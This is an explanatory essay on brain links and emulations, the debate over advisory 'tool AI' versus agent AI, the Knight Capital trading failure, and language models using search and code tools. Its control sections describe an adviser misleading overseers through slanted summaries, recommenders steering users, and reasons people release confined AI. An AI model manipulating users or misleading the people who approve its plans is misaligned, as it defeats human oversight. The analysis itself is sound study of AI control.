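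Not all implanted electrodes work, either. In 2024 Musk estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second patient were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Adding electrodes also gives the implant more data to process and send out of the skull. *Real-time, neural signal processing for high-density brain-implantable devices* identifies this as the new bottleneck now that engineers can make arrays with thousands of electrodes. A planned implant from Kampto Neurotech, a Columbia University spin-off, has 65,000 electrodes but only 1,024 channels to carry their signals, according to *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market* (Cavuoto, 2026).

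Comparing the number of electrodes with the number of axons is crude, because one electrode may pick up several neurons, and an electrode on the brain's surface blurs together the activity of a great many. The brain can also make good use of a narrow link. Cochlear implants generally use only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many users can follow everyday speech without lip-reading. But two linked brains would each have to send and receive, and the Neuralink and Paradromics devices in these trials are built to read from the brain. Neuralink's planned device for blind people would write to the visual cortex, but as of 3 December 2026 it had not yet been implanted in a person, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026).

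Neuralink's Telepathy implant lets people control devices but, despite its name, doesn't pass thoughts between people. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second on average, by the company's figures, and several of its patients have reached that range. The implant can therefore let a paralysed person control a computer about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse, which is a remarkable medical result but far short of sharing memories.

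Even a low-bandwidth link is enough to give orders to an AI agent. Neuralink's engineers have connected one patient's implant to an agent that runs on the AI model Grok and carries out tasks on his computer, as Chip.pl reported in *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026). The system is a prototype, and the company has published no detailed data on its accuracy. But a capable agent can do an hour's work from one sentence, so it gives its user much of the benefit of a high-bandwidth link and weakens the practical case for building one.

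### Would the brain accept an extension?

More electrodes alone would not be enough. Sotala and Valpola also assumed that the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs variations of one basic algorithm. If so, engineers could build an exocortex without first studying hundreds of different kinds of circuit. They cite evidence that parts of the cortex can take on new functions. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of young animals into the area that normally handles hearing, it developed visual representations. Adults can also learn a limited form of sight through a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue, which tickle at first but later start to feel like seeing.

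These results show that the cortex is flexible, especially early in life. But an adult who loses the area responsible for colour vision may never see colour again, which Sotala and Valpola attributed to specialisation during life. They acknowledged that neuroscientists disagree about how similar the circuits in different areas are. Even if there is a single algorithm, someone still has to discover it, and biologists have yet to emulate even a worm's nervous system.

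The proposal also requires the brain to treat the device as part of itself. To explain how it could, Sotala and Valpola relied on biased competition, a theory of attention. Each area of the cortex may have several interpretations of its input, such as a dark shape that could be a cat or a bag. Signals from other areas favour one interpretation over another, and the one with the most support wins, so the areas tend to settle on the same object. An exocortex that followed the same rules, and had enough connections to affect which interpretation wins, could join this process and so become part of the mind.

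The split-brain cases give this only limited support. Cutting apart the two halves of a brain divides a mind, but that doesn't show that joining two strangers' brains would create a single mind, because the halves grow up together and spend a lifetime learning each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola answered that the brain and the exocortex would learn through shared experience. They also assumed that memories could move into the exocortex, since the brain already moves them from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex. But the brain evolved to move memories between its own parts, and whether it would do so with a machine is unknown.

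Mijail Serruya, a neuroscientist who worked on the 2006 study with the 96 electrodes, doubts that the number of connections is the main limit. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) compares adding electrodes to adding USB ports to a computer, which gives more access without making the processor faster. He also expects extra cortex to be of limited use without matching additions to deeper structures such as the thalamus and basal ganglia, which work with the cortex in loops. This counts against an exocortex that imitates only the cortex.

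Serruya wants to build an external auxiliary brain for people who have lost brain tissue to a stroke, such as a surgeon who can no longer speak fluently, because an implant can't read signals from tissue that no longer exists. He treats his point about the deeper structures as a hypothesis and proposes testing it with epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers would link these patients to external modules ranging from simple rules to neural networks and living tissue. If merely passing signals between brain areas worked as well as a module that does its own processing, patients would need only the connection between those areas. Otherwise, they would need new computing tissue, natural or artificial. The results would be the first serious evidence on whether anything like an exocortex could work.

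### How an advantage becomes pressure

Sotala and Valpola raised the possibility that, if linking worked, linked minds would have such an advantage in the labour market that everyone else would come under pressure to join them, even people who would rather not link. An economist who competes for jobs with colleagues linked to physicists may have to choose between her privacy and her career. The first people to link would benefit, but their choice would also harm people who refused.

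This pressure would build slowly among biological people, because each new recruit would need surgery and perhaps years of adjustment. It could build much faster among uploads, because employers can copy the best worker. Sotala and Valpola calculated that a worker only a tenth of a percent better than the next best might end up with millions of times as many copies. If a willingness to link made uploads even slightly more productive, such uploads could soon outnumber the rest without anyone having to be persuaded, and most of the population would then care little about preserving a separate identity.

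The argument's weak point is its claim that linking makes minds more productive. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 post to a mailing list about future technology, argued that uploads would have to share information as fast as possible to compete, because much of a brain's ability comes from fast exchange between its parts. But those parts evolved to work together. Minds that share everything can also share their mistakes, and a firm may do better with two economists who disagree. The argument also depends on emulations being cheap, as Hanson's did.

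Governments could restrict linking minds, as Sotala and Valpola noted, but they might hesitate if it had military or economic value, and they might find a ban hard to enforce.

### Copies that act as one without a link

Emulations that start as copies of one person might not need a neural link to act together. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The members would remain separate programs. They would cooperate because they start with the same values, and each would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its experiences can change those values.

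Shulman expected these superorganisms to be very productive, because their members would accept the routine deletions and experiments that most people would refuse. They could also profit from the results more easily than other emulations. An improved worker who copied herself without limit would drive down her own wage, and pirates could copy her too. Members of a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers and keep the profit, without a court to enforce the agreement. If competition had pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let them outbid other emulations for computers.

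A country might ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought an emulation economy could double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them might soon dominate the rest. Superorganisms might also be readier for war. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population, ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine and replace its lost members from saved copies on new hardware.

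Shulman needed only some people to accept deletion on these terms, and he had some evidence that such people exist. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But Shulman noted that surviving through a successor is different from dying so that a sibling copy can carry on. A copy might sincerely agree to be deleted and then change her mind when her turn came.

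Shared values could also make agreements between rivals easier. Two countries run by different superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, each containing copies from both sides. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their owners would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. Trust in this arrangement depends on cutting most of the inspectors' connections. The same methods could help prevent ruinous competition among emulations, but Shulman warned that they could also give a permanent dictatorship police who never change their minds.

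### What would be hard to undo

Members of Shulman's groups accept the loss of an individual copy in advance, but two people who link their brains may find out only afterwards what they have given up. They would lose privacy first, since each might gain access to the other's thoughts and memories, including secrets that belong to other people. A doctor who linked with her husband could expose all her patients' secrets to him without their consent. If the link stored memories in a shared exocortex, disconnecting would not make him forget them.

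Separate identity could be harder to recover. Suppose Albert and Bob merge completely into a mind that Sotala and Valpola call Albob, who remembers both their lives. On some philosophical views Albob is both men, while on others he is a new person and the originals no longer exist. If Bob never agreed to the merger, then on the second view the merger looks a lot like murder. Even if both agreed, it isn't clear whether Albob has to honour Albert's contracts, or who has to honour Albob's if he later splits in two.

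Merged minds might well want to separate. Sotala and Valpola imagined two minds that merge to promote communism, study it further, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Their paper leaves open whether the two could then separate safely, and whether there is a point after which separation would cause serious damage. The danger is probably greatest for someone whose exocortex has taken over the work of a failing brain. She could ask to be disconnected from other people, but she could no longer have the device removed without losing much of her own mind.

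## The proposal to build AI as a tool that only advises

The simplest way to avoid connections that are hard to undo is to have the AI work out what to do and leave a person to do it. The best-known version of this proposal is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and he wrote the essay to explain why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

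His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings to get another, or ignore the advice. Karnofsky called such software a tool. Later writers call it "tool AI", which avoids confusion with the search engines and other tools that an AI may use.

A tool AI and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, based on the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool AI shows it to a person with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software. He expected the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of tasks.

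The Singularity Institute hoped to design an agent with goals so well chosen that people could safely let it act by itself. Karnofsky put the chance that such an agent would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design and believed it was sound. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way, whereas with a tool AI, people can correct each plan before anyone acts on it.

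He also thought a tool AI would have no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions are to display the result of a calculation, and it gains nothing if the user accepts that result. This separates it from an "oracle", an AI that has its own goals and is confined and questioned by its makers. People could use a tool AI to study what goals would be safe to give an agent.

The proposal allowed some connections. Karnofsky suggested that a tool AI might gather data through a fixed set of simple, safe actions, such as Google queries. Its operators could stop reviewing some kinds of data collection, but only after experience had shown that these worked as intended.

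### Can a person check the advice?

A plan to end a war is much harder to judge than a driving route, because a driver knows where she wants to go and can see that a road is closed. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong thread about this part of the essay, one commenter joked about a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. Two years later in the joke, the sun is shining and the only sound is crickets, which suggests that the plan killed everyone.

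Approving a plan from its summary protects people only if the summary reveals whatever they would object to. Karnofsky wanted the summary to include the likely intermediate outcomes, which would help. But in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern relays researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. Gwern adds that people check a system less as they come to trust it.

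An AI that only advises can in effect make the decisions if people always follow its advice. Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that people may lack the time, motivation or confidence to question an AI with a good record, and that officials can avoid blame by following its recommendations exactly. One of his examples is a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, their decision is a formality, and arming the robot would change little. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he imagines a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by contradicting it.

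Calling an advisory AI "in charge" overstates its role if people still reject bad advice when they see it. A firm could test whether its reviewers do so by mixing bad proposals in with real ones and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the approval step provides little protection, though it still lets the firm blame the reviewers for bad decisions.

Even Google Maps is a weaker example of a tool that only advises than it seems, because it affects traffic for everyone, including people who have never installed it. Many drivers follow its directions without thinking, and together they change the traffic it predicts. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of making local driving worse. Google presumably also runs constant experiments on its users and keeps the changes that increase use.

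YouTube's recommendations also cast doubt on the claim that an adviser has no reason to manipulate anyone. The user still chooses what to watch, but YouTube moved from predicting the next video to a reinforcement learning method that accounted for a recommendation's later effects. A researcher who worked on the change said in 2019 that it could "lead the users toward a different state", and called it the site's biggest launch improvement in two years. Whether an adviser manipulates users depends on how the developer trains it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a developer can optimise advice for good results without optimising it to be accepted, but warned that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

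### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern's first reply to Karnofsky is economic. By Amdahl's law, a person who has to approve each action limits the speed of the whole system. If approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can never make decisions more than twice as fast.

The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 30 seconds to prepare a purchase order and a manager takes 30 seconds to approve it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, each order takes 33 seconds instead of 60, so the firm processes orders only 1.8 times as fast. If the firm also drops the approval, each order takes three seconds, which is 20 times as fast. For that speed, the firm might accept somewhat more mistakes than the manager would have allowed.

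People who act on an AI's advice can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Overseers also lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake, as drivers who rely on GPS lose the ability to navigate.

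Chess is an unusually favourable example for Gwern's argument, because winning is precisely defined in the program. A travel agent program has no data showing that its user would rather miss a day of her holiday than share a room with her brother, so she gives it new information when she rejects its booking. The harder it is to specify a user's goal in advance, the more valuable her approval is.

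The speed argument is also mainly an argument against having a person approve everything. If the manager in the example reviews only one order in every hundred, the average order takes 3.3 seconds, and the firm is still about 18 times as fast as it was at the start. The firm gives up very little speed, and a person still judges the largest or strangest orders. But a person or program has to pick out those orders, and any mistake in the other 99 goes through unreviewed.

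### Does acting make a system better at answering?

In his second reply, Gwern argues that even someone who wants only good answers should prefer an agent, because a system learns and reasons better when it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and what to test.

An engineer might want to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 100°C at which a glue fails. She would need about 100 tests if she picked temperatures at random, but only seven if she started at 50 and kept halving the remaining range. For an answer to a hundredth of a degree, she would need around 10,000 random tests, or 14 by halving. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when they are random and to log(1/ε) when they are well chosen. Gwern cites this result for a simple problem of the same kind. Real problems usually offer smaller gains, but he gives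 many examples of systems that improved when their designers let them choose.

Some of the choices concern only the computation. A neural network can concentrate on the important parts of an image, or spend longer on a hard question than on an easy one. Other choices concern training. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had reached. A robot arm is an even clearer case. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would have nothing to learn from.

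These gains are real, but most don't require an AI to act on the world without approval. A network can decide how long to think without any outside connection. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer. An AI can propose the next temperature for the glue and the engineer can run the test, though this takes seven approvals. Karnofsky even allowed for searches. The disagreement comes partly from definitions. A tool AI can't learn by acting at all under Gwern's definition, while under Karnofsky's it only has to leave the final action to a person. A developer could train a system by reinforcement learning in a simulation and then sell it purely as an adviser.

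Gwern's second argument counts against Karnofsky when nobody can build a good simulation and the system needs a very large number of tests. A person can approve seven tests of a glue, but not seven million small adjustments to a robot's grip. The problem in such cases is the time approval takes, which was Gwern's first argument.

### The superset argument

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool AI. An agent can do everything a tool AI can, because it can choose only to answer questions. It can also do better when acting helps.

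He makes two assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Both are reasonable for a system that recommends videos, since it gets millions of chances and a bad recommendation wastes only a few minutes. They are much less reasonable for an AI that helps a family sell its only house, because it can't make a hundred bad sales to learn how to make a good one.

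The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool AI, whereas a buyer compares two products at a given price. Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need much more computing power to train. A developer with a fixed budget might get better answers by spending it all on a system that only answers questions.

Finally, an extra option is useful only to an AI that uses it well. An AI that can act can still limit itself to advice, but it may not do so when it should. Karnofsky worried that such an AI would sometimes act badly, and a proof that assumes it will learn not to can't settle whether it would.

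### Why people might release a confined AI

Even if AI that only advises were safe and nearly as useful as AI that acts, some people might not limit it to advice. Sotala lists reasons why people who could keep an AI confined might still let it act freely.

The most obvious incentive is profit. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, observe that firms automate work to reduce costs, save time and improve quality. An AI that ran a company could take in more information than human managers and would not waste effort on office politics, so a competitor might feel forced to appoint one too. Sotala thought an established company might hold back because a malfunction could ruin it. A start-up has less to lose and may see autonomous AI as its best chance of beating larger rivals.

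Other people might release an AI for moral or aesthetic reasons. They may believe that confining a mind is wrong, or a designer may come to think of the system almost as a child. Researchers might also release an AI because they are confident that it is safe, thinking either that it is too weak to do much damage or that they have given it good values. Someone who is dying or losing a war might rationally prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to near-certain death. Sotala's later list of people who might release an AI adds criminals and terrorists.

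After profit, developers' confidence that their systems are safe is probably the most important reason they connect them, because it requires neither bad motives nor outside pressure. Sotala noted that AI researchers at the time used no confinement safeguards and connected many systems directly to the internet. They reasonably believed that the systems were nowhere near general intelligence. But developers who have always connected their systems may not notice when that belief stops being reasonable.

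Confinement also has to work for every group that builds such a system. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 groups each independently have a 5% chance of releasing an AI in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Competition would make further releases more likely, since the first would give the other groups a reason to follow.

Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theories about safe goals, because applying them would slow the project down. He said security measures would be needed to stop such people. This is a good reply to the Institute, but in making it he concedes that a tool AI protects the world only if somebody also prevents others from building agents.

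### Knight Capital's direct connection to the market

When a firm lets software trade shares over a fast connection with no approval step, an error can cause large losses within minutes. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

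The software was a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was not an AI in the modern sense. A function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 was still on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

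In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function. On 1 August the eighth server handled 212 ordinary customer orders that Knight had received before the market opened. Once trading began, it kept buying and selling without registering that it had filled them. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

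Knight's staff were watching, but they did not have the right information or a quick way to stop the orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

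The SEC found that Knight lacked several safeguards. Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but had not linked the limit to anything that could stop trading. It did not require a second technician to review the installation and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

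Gwern uses the case to support his economic argument, because a high-speed trading firm could not put many people in the loop and stay profitable. His point holds for approving individual trades, since the router made nearly 1,500 a second. But an automatic limit would have stopped the orders without slowing normal trading, and a second look at the installation might have taken a few minutes. Knight had strong financial reasons to take these precautions and still did not, which suggests that even a company that bears most of the loss may underestimate the risk of a connection.

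In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Sotala draws a different lesson from Knight, that firms will entrust enormous sums to software if the possible profit is large enough. Automated trading did continue, but regulators set some of its terms.

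### Law and liability

The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 that made brokers responsible for controlling the risks of their market access. Brokers must have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, so the controls the rule requires probably matter more than the fines.

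The rules require limits on what trading software can do, not a person's approval of each order. Such limits are a middle option between Karnofsky's tool AI and an unrestricted agent, and they suit fast work much better than approval does. They work well in trading because a regulator can express much of the danger as a number of shares or dollars. An AI could not use a comparable number to identify e-mails that might end a friendship.

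Liability can also preserve approval steps when mistakes are expensive. A company may want a named employee to sign a contract to make clear who agreed to the terms. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the possibility of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the economic pressure will remain. But Sotala's point about blame applies here too. If the employee is safe from criticism whenever she follows the AI's recommendation, she may sign the contract without reading it.

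### Bounded services and language models as forklifts

Drexler thought the choice between a passive adviser and an all-purpose agent was too narrow. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a particular task, such as translation. Together, the services could eventually do anything an all-purpose agent could, including develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarises this as a future in which AI is a better version of much the same thing we have today.

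Drexler also argued that human oversight need not create this bottleneck in AI research, because people can guide and monitor the process from outside its main loop rather than take part in it. A manager who sets a budget each morning and reads a report each evening does not delay the work in between. He also claimed that competition gives firms little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for choices that a company makes a few times a year, since a board that takes a week to consider a merger loses little to a rival whose AI decides in a minute. It is much less plausible for trading, where a minute's delay matters. Drexler accepted that AI which acts on the world raises different concerns from basic research.

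Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, questioned Gwern's claim that acting is what makes a system intelligent. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that a language model adds intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI, as a forklift adds strength to its driver. He argued that models like GPT get most of their ability from learning to predict a fixed collection of text. This takes trillions of small adjustments, far too many to make if the system had to act and wait for a result each time. He estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5, and that the training that turned it into a chatbot was a small addition.

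If Barak is right, a disconnected model supplies most of the intelligence, and an agent is one specialised use of it. Because he did not claim that people would always stay in the loop or that agents were useless, his argument answers Gwern's second reply better than the first. The argument also has a weakness, because the 99.9% figure measures computing rather than value, and the last 0.1% may be what makes a model useful enough to sell. The figure also applies less the more a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning.

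### What the products of 2025 and 2026 bear out

Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from action. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted in Willison (2026), describes an agent such as Codex, the company's programming agent, as a model plus instructions and tools, inside software that can carry out tasks. A developer can put an approval step between the model's calculation and the software's action, where Karnofsky wanted one.

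But the separation also makes the approval step easy to remove. Karnofsky expected tool AI to be the normal form of advanced AI, but developers now sell the same kinds of models both as advisers and as agents. A system administrator who commented on his essay in 2012 came closer to predicting this when he described his own habit of writing a program to answer a question and then, once it was reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression, but said he had learned to do it safely only through long experience and many errors.

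Users have followed the same path without much pressure from rivals. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, from Second Thoughts, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build personal software linked to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp, Google Calendar and many other services. Most of the links took a weekend to finish, in a project the piece says would have been insane to consider a year earlier. Gwern's argument that people want finished work more than advice explains this well. An agent can also build connections for its user and so make the next ones much easier to build, a point that Gwern and Karnofsky left out.

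The evidence for Gwern's prediction about approval steps is more mixed. Many large organisations are scaling up agents, but relatively few in EY's survey let agents start financial transactions or sign contracts. This is roughly what we would expect if liability keeps people involved when mistakes are expensive, although some firms may not have found a use for an agent that spends money. Gwern's claim that the pressure "will always be there" is hard to test because it fits both fast and slow adoption.

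Drexler's prediction also partly fits the survey, since most firms have not handed their most consequential decisions to AI. But a single general model now does translation, programming and much else, which fits Barak's forklift analogy better than Drexler's picture of separate services.

In his list, Sotala assumed that someone would first confine an AI and then decide to release it. Nobody made that decision for most commercial agents. Developers and users added connections one at a time, usually because each seemed useful and safe enough. Of the reasons Sotala listed, profit and confidence are the closest to this. Many of the organisations in EY's survey also could not be sure of halting an agent immediately, the kind of control Knight's staff needed on the morning of 1 August 2012.

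## Language models given search engines and code

Gwern predicted that a system able to act would also give better answers. Search engines and code interpreters (programs that run code and return its output) make this easy to test, because researchers can ask a model the same questions with and without them. In most of the experiments below, the model could look things up and calculate but could change very little outside itself, so almost any benefit had to be in its answers.

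### How a model uses a tool

Suppose a user asks how many days it would take to walk the length of the Nile at 23 kilometres a day. A model may misremember the river's length or get the division wrong. The software running the model lets it use a search engine and a calculator.

The model starts its answer as usual, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it needs the length, it writes the name of the search tool and a query such as "length of the Nile in km", followed by a marker that ends the request. The harness detects the marker, pauses the model, runs the search and adds the result, 6,853 km, to the text the model is reading. The model then resumes and writes a second request, to divide 6,853 by 23. The harness adds the result, 297.96, and the model answers that the walk would take about 298 days.

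Wrong search results and error messages reach the model in the same form as correct results. An error message can be useful if it helps the model fix its request.

The Nile question needs two requests, one after the other, because the model can't write the division until it has the length. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) distinguishes models that can make only one request before answering from those that can make requests at any point. Many current systems also have tools that save data between requests. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that keeps variables and partial results from one request to the next, so a model that makes a mistake halfway through a long calculation can correct it without starting again.

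### WebGPT

A model trained only on ordinary text can't use a browser, because it hasn't learned the commands. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught these commands to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They built a text-only browser in which the model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its progress, which was its only memory of earlier steps. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer supported by the passages it had quoted.

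The training data included about 6,000 examples of people using this browser to answer questions. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the team used most of these comparisons to train another model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted rating. Human judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

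The team also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The models had 760 million, 13 billion or 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Every WebGPT model gave a larger share of true answers than every GPT-3 model without a browser, so the smallest WebGPT model beat a GPT-3 model 230 times its size.

The browser was only one reason for this. The WebGPT models had also learned from human demonstrations, and even the smallest picked the best of four answers. People graded WebGPT's answers, while an automated measure graded GPT-3's. The questions were also unusually hard for models without external tools, and larger versions of GPT-3 did not give more answers that were both true and informative. The largest WebGPT model gave such answers 54% of the time, less often than people did.

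### Toolformer

Collecting thousands of human demonstrations is expensive. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a model to use tools with only a handful of examples per tool. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system.

GPT-J first inserted possible tool requests into a large collection of web pages. The researchers ran the requests and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. In a sentence giving the length of the Nile, for example, GPT-J inserted a question about the length just before the number, and seeing the answer made the number much easier to predict.

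To measure this, they used the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the following words badly. Let L⁺ be the loss when the model sees both a request and its result. Let L⁻ be the loss without the request, or with the request but no result, whichever is lower. They kept the request only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they chose for each tool. Comparing L⁺ with the lower of the two alternatives ensures that the result itself has to help, since the wording of a question can sometimes give away the answer.

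The Nile request reduced the loss by 2.08. A request to divide 85 patients by 23, in a sentence where 23 was a percentage, slightly increased the loss. The method wasn't perfect, since a search for "Fast train success" reduced the loss by 0.92 even though it only found the chart history of a song. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving requests and called the result Toolformer.

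The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. GPT-3 is about 25 times as large as the other models.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

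On the arithmetic problems, a calculator improved results more than a 25-fold increase in model size did. Toolformer got most of the missing facts from a tool that was itself a language model trained to answer factual questions, which makes that result less impressive. On the last two tests, Toolformer had to rely mostly on Wikipedia search and did worse than GPT-3. Schick and colleagues blamed the simple search engine, which often returned poor matches, and Toolformer's inability to rephrase a query. Toolformer also could not use one tool's output as another's input, so it could not have answered the question about walking the Nile.

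When the researchers repeated the experiment with models of different sizes, those with fewer than about 775 million parameters gained little from any tool except Wikipedia search, which was easier to use. Above that size, a developer has a strong financial reason to connect a model to tools, because a small model with a calculator is much cheaper to run than a model 25 times as large.

### Training with the tools switched on

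Toolformer learned to use tools from text that contained useful requests to them. Other early systems relied on instructions or worked examples. PAL, one of several listed in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025), improved a model's mathematics by having it write short programs as part of its reasoning. In 2025 many researchers turned to reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools, and *PruneTIR* (2026) cites eight papers from that year that did so.

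In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) used this approach to train Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model tried each problem eight times and could run Python code as it worked. Rewarding the attempts that ended with the right answer also reinforced the model's choices about when to run code and what code to run, so it didn't need to be shown examples of good requests.

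Nakano and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on WebGPT in 2021 but left it out of their main models because it added little once the model could choose the best of many answers. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics better because a program can check whether a numerical answer is right, whereas WebGPT had to rely on a prediction of what people would like.

This kind of training can make a tool hard to remove. The harness can simply stop offering the tool, but the model has practised solving problems with it, and its habits may not work well without it. These habits can become strong. When Lin and Xu gave extra credit to correct solutions that used code early, the model began running code after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. The average number of times it ran code on each problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and on one hard problem the median rose from 2 to 13. The model's accuracy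 on the test did not measurably change.

Breaking a model's habit of using tools may require more training. *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024) points out that making a model unlearn knowledge is generally difficult, and that examples of successful tool use don't teach it when not to use a tool. Some designs keep the tool skill in a separate part that developers can remove. Without such a design, a customer who buys a model trained with code and search has good reason to provide both, even for work where they carry some risk.

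### What tools can add in principle

Reinforcement learning without tools may be limited in what it can teach a model to solve. According to a theory that Lin and Xu adopt, it makes a model's existing ways of solving problems more or less likely but can't produce a solution that the model had no chance of finding before. Lin and Xu prove that a tool can raise this limit. Like Gwern's superset argument, their proof starts from the fact that a model with a tool need not use it. They then only have to show that the tool makes one kind of problem solvable that wasn't before.

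The proof uses a problem whose answer includes the output of a function that behaves as if it were random. If the output is m bits long, a model that can't run the function has to guess, and its chance of being right is 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A model that can run the function gets the output every time. The proof is sound, but the problem was designed to be nearly impossible without the tool, so we can learn little from it about how much tools help with ordinary work.

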